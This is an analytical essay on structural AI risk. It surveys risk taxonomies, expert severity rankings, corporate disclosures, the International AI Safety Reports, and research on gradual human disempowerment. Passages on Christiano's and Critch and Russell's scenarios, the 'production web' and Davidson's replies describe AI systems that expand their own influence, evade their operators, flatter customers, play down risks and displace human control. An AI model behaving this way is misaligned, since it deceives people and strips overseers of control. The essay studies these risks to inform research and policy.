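*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), compiled by a group based mainly at MIT, is the best count of lists of AI risks. It takes 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks and sorts them into 24 types. Of these documents, 41% cover the concentration of power and the unfair sharing of benefits, 27% cover governance failure (rules and oversight that don't keep up), and 21% cover "competitive dynamics", meaning racing at the expense of safety. By comparison, 60% cover weapons and cyberattacks. Dangerous capabilities, the main target of the rules on frontier models, appear in only 26%, not much more than competitive dynamics.

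These shares combine documents from a decade. The repository also records which types each document covers, so the documents can be counted by period. The table leaves out two of the 74 documents because they contained no risks that the team could classify.

| Year of document | Documents | Competitive dynamics | Concentration of power | Governance failure | At least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
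| 2016 to 2022 | 16 | 3 (19%) | 8 (50%) | 7 (44%) | 12 (75%) |
| 2023 | 25 | 4 (16%) | 9 (36%) | 7 (28%) | 12 (48%) |
| 2024 and 2025 | 31 | 7 (23%) | 12 (39%) | 6 (19%) | 17 (55%) |

Structural subjects didn't disappear, but they became less common after 2022. The fall is mainly in governance failure. About the same number of documents covered it in each period, while the total number of documents grew. GovAI's research followed a similar pattern. Competitive dynamics were never common and stayed at about a fifth of documents. The numbers are small, and the totals for competition and power are about one document lower than the published percentages imply, so a few different coding decisions could change the trend.

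The repository may also undercount structural risk. Slattery and colleagues left out documents that cover only one category of risk, such as studies devoted to nuclear stability or to races between developers. One person coded each risk and assigned it to the single type that fitted best, so a document that discusses competition as a cause of other dangers may be counted as not covering competition. The British government's 2023 entry is almost certainly its *Frontier AI* discussion paper, which discusses both competition and concentration of power but is counted under neither.

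The repository's second classification has the same difficulty. It sorts risks by who caused them (a human, an AI system, or "other") and by whether the result was intended. It attributes 38% of the risks to people and 42% to AI systems, and classes 35% as intended and 35% as unintended. Both questions are about agency, much like the older division into accident and misuse. A risk that comes mainly from incentives fits naturally only under "other", which also holds every case too vague to classify. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme simplifies risks arising from interactions between people and machines.

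Clarke and Whittlestone's view of structure as a lens helps to explain this. Lists of risks usually consist of bad outcomes, and competition is a reason why several of those outcomes become more likely. The repository's team started with a 2022 classification of the risks of language models by DeepMind researchers and others, but had to extend it because risks from competition and failures of governance didn't fit.

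### How experts rank it

The repository doesn't measure severity, so the same team asked experts about it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk in universities, companies, governments and non-profits. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

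Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm for the years up to 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. An expert who gave 10 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 25 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic would be predicting an average severity of 3.35 and a 20% probability of catastrophe.

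Assuming no new safeguards, competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, at 3.49. Concentration of power came next at 3.47. The experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 18.0% for concentration of power. The confidence intervals overlap substantially (12.0 to 21.6% for competition and 16.9 to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities), so the exact order means little. But competition clearly ranks near the top, although only about a fifth of published lists include it.

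Saeri and colleagues also asked about a future in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce risks. The estimate for competition fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops. Dangerous capabilities fell to 12% and concentration of power to 11%. The drop for competition doesn't necessarily mean that races are among the easier risks to fix, because the question assumed that organisations and governments would make the effort. The difficulty with a race is getting them to do so while their rivals might not. Saeri and colleagues also say they can't tell whether a large drop means that a risk is easy to reduce or just that it started high.

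The ranking has other weaknesses. Each person rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and people who study AI races may worry about them more than others. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), and competition wasn't in the top five. Domain experts also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records. Competition causes harm through other risks, such as the release of an unsafe model, so some imagined disasters are probably counted under both.

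The experts assigned most of the responsibility for reducing nearly all the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues note that these two groups can weaken together, because developers under competitive pressure have a reason to lobby for softer rules. They think concentration of power and inequality are matters for competition policy and labour protections, and that safeguards inside models can't fix them.

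### What large companies say

In October 2026 the team published *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues 2026), a study of what big companies tell the public about AI risks. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The team collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, used a language model to find passages that acknowledge any of the 24 risks, and had people check the results. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it said nothing about a response.

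Of the 100 largest companies, 32% mentioned no AI risk. Discrimination was the most common subject, at 41%. None acknowledged competitive dynamics or the concentration of power, and 7% acknowledged governance failure. Across all 24 risks, how severe the experts considered a risk had no clear relationship with how many companies mentioned it (rank correlation −0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

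The table brings the three studies together. The experts' figures assume no new safeguards.

| Risk | Published lists that include it | Experts' probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Largest 100 companies that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Governance failure | 27% | about 14% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 21.5% | 4% |
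| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 21.0% | 35% |
| False information | 37% | 12.8% | 16% |

Companies also say little about some risks that aren't structural. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 mentioned discrimination and only two mentioned misalignment. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks that might hurt their own finances and neglect harms that fall on everyone else. This would explain why companies report cyberattacks much more often than dangerous capabilities, although the experts rated the two almost equally severe.

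It also explains the zero for competition. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of American annual filings which found that legal and competitive concerns dominate what companies say about AI risk. But the passages on competition are generally about the danger to the company from its rivals, whereas the repository's category covers the danger to everyone else from companies trying to keep up. A firm that warns its shareholders about falling behind would be unlikely to add that the pressure to keep up makes its products less safe, and its lawyers would probably advise against saying so.

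An important gap in the study is that it left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange. It also recorded what companies wrote, not what they did. A company may manage a risk without writing about it, or write about a risk and do nothing. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk, so outsiders can't tell what most of the measures are for.

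The evidence that the law treats risks unevenly is better. California's SB 53 and the compulsory part of the EU's code require developers to address the risk of AI helping people with weapons and cyberattacks, which experts rank high and many companies mention. Neither requires anyone to assess competition between developers, which the experts ranked about as high.

Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report on a common core of risks, plus others chosen according to their industry and their role in AI. They point to climate reporting in Britain, where companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them publish the figures. Reporting on a race between AI companies would probably achieve less. A company can measure and reduce its own emissions without others' help, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a competitor's launch date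 shortened a company's safety tests, and a company that admitted to cutting its tests short would still face the same pressure from that competitor.

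## Do the International AI Safety Reports restore the three-part division?

Governments have also commissioned their own assessment of AI risks. Countries at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The resulting International AI Safety Report has appeared in an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired all three.

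Every edition divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two are close to misuse and accident, and the third takes roughly the place of structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division. But the reports define this third category by how widely AI is used, not by the incentives behind the harm, so it covers only part of the 2019 idea.

### How the Safety Report is written

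A team of researchers writes each edition and has the final say over its content. A panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU and the UN comments on drafts, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined the panel for the first full edition. The number of contributors has grown with each edition, from 75 to 96 to more than 100. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also review drafts of the full editions. But the UK government, which provides the secretariat, says neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the first full edition.

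The reports summarise published research and make no policy recommendations. This affects structural risks more than others, because their remedies are mostly political. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio et al., 2024) discusses only technical ways to reduce risk, although it calls political, legal and social measures "equally important".

Many contributors knew the structural arguments well, so if structural causes have a small place in the Safety Report, ignorance is not the reason. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI and Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2020 report on epistemic security, helped write the January 2025 edition. Allan Dafoe and Jess Whittlestone informally reviewed the 2026 edition.

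### What counts as systemic

The reports' definition of systemic risks has stayed fairly stable. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), described them as going "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models" and linked them to widespread deployment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines them as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and notes that the EU's AI Act uses the term differently. The Act's definition starts from what the most advanced models can do, which is almost the opposite approach.

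The list of systemic risks changed much more than the definition.

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global divide in AI research | Yes | Yes | No, but inequality between countries appears under labour markets |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | Yes | Single points of failure moved to the chapter on risk management |
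| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

Five of the six original subjects no longer have their own sections in the 2026 report. Bengio writes in the foreword that, after extensive consultation, the report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. His reasons are that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel. A footnote lists bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as examples of omitted topics. It doesn't mention market concentration or the research divide, so readers have to assume that these were left out for the same reasons.

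The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has taken up some of this. Its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) has sections on AI's economic and environmental implications and on human rights, information and democracy. This looks like a division of labour, as did the Bletchley summit's agenda, which left misinformation and mass automation to other bodies. But the assessment most closely tied to the AI safety summits now covers fewer effects on society.

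The criterion doesn't explain the choices very well either. Bengio et al. had traced market concentration directly to the cost of building frontier models. If a model costs $200 million to develop, a company with 100 million users has to recover $2 from each, while a company with one million users has to recover $200. The larger company also collects more user data, which it can use to improve its next model. In 2025 three companies controlled about two thirds of the world's cloud computing services. Market concentration seems at least as much a frontier issue as lonely people growing attached to chatbots, which the 2026 edition covers at length.

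### How well does the third category match structural risk?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of whether one better-behaved agent would have helped gives mixed results for the Safety Report's list.

Labour market risks clearly count as structural, as did the job risks addressed in Biden's 2023 order. So do the research divide and market concentration. A single university in a poor country can't do much about the price of AI chips, and subsidies for small firms may not help for long, because large companies tend to buy the firms that grow.

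Single points of failure are partly structural. Bengio and his co-writers warned in 2024 that banks relying on the same model might make similar decisions at the same moment and destabilise markets. No single bank would have acted unreasonably. But Bengio and his co-writers also gave the example of an attack that disables a widely used AI service, and in that case a developer with better security could prevent much of the damage.

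Privacy mostly fails the test, at least as the Safety Report treated it. Its examples were models that leak personal information from their training data, which is close to an accident, and malicious people who use AI to search for sensitive details, which is misuse. The 2019 example of eroding privacy instead concerned companies collecting more data because AI had made the data more valuable.

Human autonomy, the subject added in 2026, also mixes structural and non-structural risks. Most of its evidence is about individuals. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI support for several months were about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. A hospital or a software designer could address both problems. The more structural possibility is that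 many people lose skills at once, until societies can no longer oversee the AI systems they depend on. Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects "highly speculative" and say that methods to measure them are lacking. They distinguish this passive loss of control, through over-reliance on AI, from active loss of control, in which a system evades its operators. They classify the active kind under malfunctions. The passive kind is the main concern of research on gradual disempowerment.

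Some subjects from the older structural literature have little or no place in the third category. Nuclear stability is missing largely because the Safety Report has covered general-purpose AI from the start, and the interim edition left military uses of narrow AI to other forums. Software that analyses radar images to find missile launchers would usually be narrow AI, so the most thoroughly researched structural risk fell outside the report's scope. The reports first covered epistemic security under malicious use, as the manipulation of public opinion. The 2026 edition treats a small part of it as a systemic risk, since its section on autonomy discusses how AI-generated content could lower the quality of the information people rely on, even when nobody means to deceive them.

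### Competition as a background condition

The reports have never classed competition between developers as a systemic risk. The interim edition classed it as a "cross-cutting societal risk factor", which it defined as a condition that makes other risks more likely or more severe. Bengio's summary of that edition on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, describes such factors as "underpinning" the risks.

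The interim edition explains that a leading model costs a great deal to develop and little to supply to each extra user, so the company with the best product can quickly take most of the market. Competing developers therefore have a strong reason to build the most capable model as fast as possible and little reason to spend time on safety. Governments can come under similar pressure if they compete for AI companies by offering lax rules.

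The January 2025 edition dropped the separate treatment of risk factors and moved societal obstacles into the chapter on technical risk management. Competition was not among its six systemic risks but was still part of its account, since the 2026 edition cites the 2025 edition for the point that economic incentives and strategic pressures shape deployment decisions.

The 2026 report discusses competition mainly under "market failures", in a list of ten challenges for risk management. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, and that countries may face a similar trade-off if they think others are not taking comparable precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited. The section on loss of control adds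 that the same pressures could lead companies to give AI agents more permissions than they should.

The Safety Report therefore has a category for AI's effect on structure but treats structure's effect on AI only as background. Clarke and Whittlestone saw structure as a lens, so they would probably approve.

The arrangement has a practical drawback, though. In the 2026 report, each risk has its own section covering recent findings, evidence gaps, possible mitigations and challenges for policymakers, while competition gets two paragraphs. This format doesn't require anyone to work out how much testing time companies have given up because of their rivals, or which agreements have reduced the pressure. An official can read several pages on what AI can do with biological weapons and what might help, but will find only an explanation of why races between developers are a problem.

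### What the evidence on jobs shows

Labour markets are the only subject to appear as a systemic risk in all three editions, so they best show how the evidence has developed. The most quoted estimate, which hasn't changed, is that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with some of their tasks. The figure is often mistaken for a forecast of job losses, but exposure can also raise wages.

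Suppose, for example, that AI lets the staff of a translation firm produce 25% more per hour. If customers want no more translations than before, the firm needs only 80% of the hours (1 ÷ 1.25). If lower prices lead customers to order 25% more, it needs as many hours as before, and if they order 50% more, it needs 20% more hours. The outcome depends on demand as well as on the technology. It also depends on which tasks AI takes over. According to Bengio and colleagues, automating the expert parts of a job tends to open it to more people and lower its pay, while automating the simple parts tends to raise pay and reduce the number of jobs.

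Their evidence, all published before December 2025, points in several directions:

- Adoption is fast but uneven. In December 2024, 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI, and about half a year later 46% did. More than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, but under 10% do in many poorer countries.
- Productivity usually rises by 20 to 60% in controlled studies and by 15 to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces.
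- National studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment.
- Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.
- In the United States, employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen for younger workers and held steady or grown for older ones. In Britain, highly exposed firms have slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff.

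The national results and the results for young workers can both be true. If young people in exposed jobs made up 2% of a workforce and 15% of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by 0.3%, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily hide. But slow hiring of young people can have other causes, such as high interest rates. Most of these studies also infer AI's effect from how exposed an occupation is, because there is little data on who uses AI at work.

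Economists disagree more about AI's future effects on work than about its present ones. Some expect new kinds of work to replace what AI takes over, as happened after earlier waves of automation, though displaced workers often suffered in the meantime. Others think wages and employment could fall a lot if AI becomes cheaper than people at nearly every task. In May 2024 Bengio and his co-authors reported that economists considered such extreme scenarios "relatively fringe". The 2026 edition drops that description and presents them as one side of a disagreement.

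Competition also affects how well the remedies would work. One proposal in the 2026 edition is to pace the deployment of AI so that workers have time to adapt. A firm that did this alone would have higher costs than rivals that automated sooner, and Bengio and colleagues expect that competitive pressure to automate will grow as AI becomes cheaper. Retraining doesn't have that problem, but studies of its effectiveness have had mixed results.

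### What governments have done with it

Governments have used the Safety Report mostly as a common starting point for summits. Its organisers presented the interim edition at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition in Paris in February 2025. In February 2026, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the launch, said the findings would inform discussions at India's AI Impact Summit later that month. Some governments also summarise the report for their own citizens. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, for example, lists malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and illustrates systemic risks with the labour market.

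The systemic chapters are much harder to connect to particular decisions. Because the Safety Report doesn't recommend policies, a government can agree with its account of AI and jobs without committing itself to anything. The AI risk rules that have become binding, in the EU and California, concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the report puts in its other two categories.

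The forewords give a small clue to what politicians take from the reports. Six ministers have signed one, three from Britain and one each from South Korea, France and India. Only India's, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions systemic risks. He describes the 2026 edition as covering "wider impacts on labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power", although it has no section on concentration of power. He also calls fair access to computing power and data essential for India and the Global South, but the writers had just removed the section on the research divide, which covered that subject.

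## What does research on gradual disempowerment add to the 2019 idea?

Research on gradual disempowerment focuses on the passive loss of control that the International AI Safety Report covers only briefly. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces them in the work that keeps all three going. The term comes from a January 2025 paper, but researchers had described similar processes since 2019.

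### Stories without a villain

In March 2019, about a month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*. He doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In the first half of his alternative, machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". For example, it is easier to train a system to increase the hours people spend on a service than to improve their lives. If thousands of companies and agencies pursue measurable goals this way, the result could be a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In the second half, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

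Two years later, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. A "robust agent-agnostic process", such as a war or an economy, depends little on which agents carry out which parts of it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained that it shifts attention from what particular firms do to the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of whether one better-behaved agent would have helped.

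*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-wide harms by accountability. If a unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the technology, the type of harm depends on whether the group expected a major effect on society, whether it expected serious risk, and whether it meant to harm anyone. One of these types, "willful indifference", covers the reckless companies that Krueger thought the words "accident" and "misuse" leave out. If no such group is accountable, the type is "diffusion of responsibility", for which Critch and Russell cite the 2019 essay.

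They illustrate it with an algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested within a year. Employers use it to reject applicants, so innocent people who resemble past convicts can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm and watch the unemployed more closely, and the arrests that follow confirm its predictions.

In that story some people lose their economic and legal standing. In their "production web", everyone does:

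1. Companies adopt AI because it helps them, at first as an assistant to managers.
2. Companies that automate fully can make deals faster, and they prefer to trade with others like themselves, so control passes gradually from people to AI.
3. People can't agree on when to slow this down, or by how much.
4. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy, freight and manufacturing come to supply each other with everything they need. They then have no commercial reason to protect people, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

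The production web story needs to explain why human owners lose control, because a fully automated company could also be well aligned, meaning that it does what its shareholders want. Such a company would trade as fast as its rivals, and it would have reason to protect the air and water its shareholders need. In Critch and Russell's version, the companies learned to pursue a vague mixture of profit, size and status by imitating human managers. Grey and Segerie include the production web in their textbook chapter as one of two scenarios for how AI could lead to catastrophe.

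### What keeps institutions on people's side

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and three others, offers a more general reason. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas, so a system that treats people badly enough weakens itself. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it, and AI could remove it by doing the same work better and more cheaply.

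People are on both sides of most economic transactions. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, people earn less and so have less influence over what firms produce. A firm that insists on human decisions about investment and supplies will be slower than its rivals. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for human staff but face few such costs for AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which makes the switch to AI harder to avoid.

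Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture, treating ideas as competing to spread. Harmful ideologies have always faced a limit, because a community that an ideology ruins can't go on spreading it. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what circulates. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. The pattern persisted through machines, but people did most of the spreading, and it did little harm.

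States need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that angers them risks a coup. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would make a government depend less on their consent, and might let it stop protests before they had any effect. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need AI to understand their rights.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live very well, with growing wealth and low crime, while having less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, for example because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. The loss of influence could be permanent in both cases, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction.

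### A government that needs its workers less

Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and need less from their citizens. The table illustrates this with invented figures, except for the starting wage share of 60%, which is real. In this example, the government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits, at 20%.

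| | Economy before AI | Economy with AI doing most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 400 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 340 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 18 |
| Tax on capital | 8 | 68 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 21% |
| Revenue lost if half the workers strike | 50% | 10% |

Workers earn the same as before, and the government collects more than three times as much, so it could build better schools and hospitals. But it now has less reason to fear a strike. In the first economy, a strike by half the workforce also stops half the machinery, and the government loses 13 of its 26 units of revenue. In the second, the machines keep running, and the government loses 9 of its 86 units.

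The example also shows a gap in the argument. The government now depends on whoever receives the 340 units of capital income. If these are human shareholders, power has passed from workers to owners, and AI has no power of its own. Money from other sources also doesn't always make a government independent of its citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, though it also taxes wages heavily and so still depends on workers.

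### Why one institution might not rescue another

Fixing the economy through the state could make people dependent on it. Suppose the government in the example gives half of its capital tax, 34 units, to workers who own no capital. They keep 42 units of their wages after tax, so their income rises to 76, 81% more than before. But 45% of that income now comes from the government, which could threaten to withhold it, whereas workers used to have leverage over the state as taxpayers.

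Kulveit and colleagues expect the same difficulty elsewhere. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. If voters get more direct control over the state, AI-made culture can influence the state more by shaping what voters want. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

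Links between institutions can also preserve what is good. For example, prosperous, well-informed voters tend to elect governments that keep them that way. Kulveit and colleagues respond that the economy, culture and the state all face an incentive to replace people at the same time, so none of them can be relied on to protect the others. This is plausible if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything within a short period. If it takes over some kinds of work decades before others, the institutions that still need people have much more time to react.

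### What is shared with 2019 and what is new

Kulveit and colleagues agree with Zwetsloot and Dafoe that AI can cause harm even when nothing malfunctions and no one is to blame. Both groups see competition as the main cause and think technical work on individual AI systems can't solve the problem alone. They also both ask for help from social scientists and historians.

The 2019 essay treated job losses, monopoly and the erosion of privacy as separate examples. Kulveit and colleagues join such effects into one process and explain why institutions had served people in the first place. They also claim that people could lose their influence permanently, whereas a later government could in principle break up a monopoly or pass a privacy law. The essay did not make this claim, but Dafoe's 2020 list of pathways to catastrophe already included value erosion and the permanent lock-in of bad values.

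The feedback between institutions matters most because it threatens the 2019 remedy of binding all competitors at once. If legislatures, agencies and courts gradually come to need citizens less and AI companies more, they become less likely to impose that remedy, so it works only if governments use it early.

Kulveit and colleagues don't cite the 2019 essay, but they do cite Christiano's post, Critch and Russell's classification, and a 2015 article in which Dafoe argued that economic and military competition limits what societies can choose in the long run, even when everyone is free to choose otherwise for a while. Their survey of earlier work begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks. So they came to these ideas mainly through the literature on existential risk, and the essay appears only indirectly, through Critch and Russell. At least one of them, Krueger,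 knew the concept of structural risk, since he had recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's explanation of it in 2023.

### Would the people in charge see it coming?

Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. If their AI is well aligned, the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states can ask it where events are heading and get a truthful answer. They are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach an agreement. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would end up powerless. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

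Defenders of the argument reply that an AI can be aligned with an institution without being aligned with the person who runs it. A ministry's AI would follow the ministry's rules and interests, and the minister might only sign what it produced. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the name of a king who has no say over it. But British kings did not lose their power through slow drift alone. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II was driven from the throne. The example shows that a ruler can keep formal authority without real power, but it is poor evidence that slow drift is enough to cause this.

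A better reply is that people don't always act on good advice. A company head might knowingly accept a lifetime of wealth in exchange for AI taking over afterwards, and rivals who refused the same deal would fall behind. Even if all the leaders wanted to cooperate, they would have to agree on how to divide the gains. Governments have acted slowly on climate change despite decades of sound advice, although far more countries have to cooperate on that than on AI.

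Davidson thinks the gradual disempowerment argument is most distinctive if AI is only somewhat misaligned, so that it doesn't try to seize power but also doesn't represent people's interests well. He doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment while disempowerment unfolded. He thinks they would either improve alignment or prove so untrustworthy that the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

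He also tried to build the strongest version of the argument, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, about 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who increasingly prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. People who want truthful AI can still buy it, but they are less keen to deploy AI or start AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Developers know how to make trustworthy AI but mostly don't, because few customers want it. The objection about good advice doesn't defeat this version, which is also the most structural one.

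The same consideration weakens a reader's argument, in the comments under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, that "corrigibility" would solve exactly this problem. Corrigible AI is, roughly, AI that helps people correct it. It could help a great deal, but only if companies choose to build it and customers choose to use it.

Davidson would also postpone most work on the problem, because a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond later with more knowledge and better AI. But their ability to respond may weaken in the meantime, and in the production web scenario, people struggle to recognize the turning point as it happens. Waiting is reasonable if somebody is tracking the early signs, but much less so otherwise.

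### Ownership and votes

People who lose their wages could still own shares. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

Kulveit and colleagues give an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs, because owning old assets isn't enough when growth comes from new ones. Suppose a family owns 1% of an economy that grows by 10% a year, while its own wealth grows by 3%. After 20 years it owns about 0.27% of the economy, although it is 81% richer. This is also a practical problem today, because most Americans and Canadians have had no legal way to buy shares in the leading private AI companies.

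Davidson answers that people can have AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists do today. That would work for people who have capital and access to the best investments. Others would depend on the state to tax and redistribute, and they would be less secure than workers, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn. The case that most people could lose influence is therefore strong, but the case that everybody would is weak.

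*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the strictest definition of permanent disempowerment. People must have lost the practical ability to set important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules, and have no realistic way of getting it back. Delegating decisions doesn't count in itself, since people do that all the time and can usually reverse it. By this standard, voters in a country that let AI draft its laws would still be in control if they could in practice throw out both the drafts and the system that wrote them.

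### Past automation and organised resistance

Labour's share of income held steady through a century of automation, which is good evidence that earlier machines didn't end human influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do what the machines couldn't. A calculator needs someone who knows what to calculate, but AI could eventually do that too. They include a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while as AI spreads and then collapse shortly before it can do everything. Rising wages today would therefore not refute the argument. The argument's strength depends almost entirely on whether AI will come to do nearly all work, and present evidence on jobs can't settle that.

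In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it, and he focuses on resistance. Luddites smashed power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters made AI an issue in their 2023 strike. The workers threatened today are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls its companies more tightly. He thinks the largest disruption might come from conflict over what people expect AI to do, before it can do it.

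This corrects a weakness, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about political conflict beyond suggesting that AI-equipped police could suppress it. But the charge that they ignore restraining forces is too strong. They discuss regulation, redistribution and cultural resistance, and argue that each could backfire or lose out to competition. They write that if some countries limit AI to protect their citizens, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. The Luddites show that people resist, but they lost, so their example doesn't show that resistance works.

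### Can anyone measure it?

Relative disempowerment is meant to look like prosperity, so growth, falling crime and good public services don't count against it. That makes the argument hard to refute from the outside. Kulveit and colleagues try to deal with this by proposing things to measure:

- In the economy, the share of GDP that goes to AI, separately from labour and other capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI makes.
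- In culture, how much widely consumed content people still create, and how many close relationships they have with AI.
- In politics, how complex legislation has become, and how far AI takes part in making policy, judging cases and keeping order.

"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that it has no way to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, or to identify the tipping points. Growing legal complexity, for example, is hard to interpret as a sign of displacement because laws were getting longer well before AI. Governments' dependence on their citizens is easier to test. Researchers could check whether governments that come to rely less on wage taxes also become less responsive to voters. If they don't, a central link in the argument would be in doubt.

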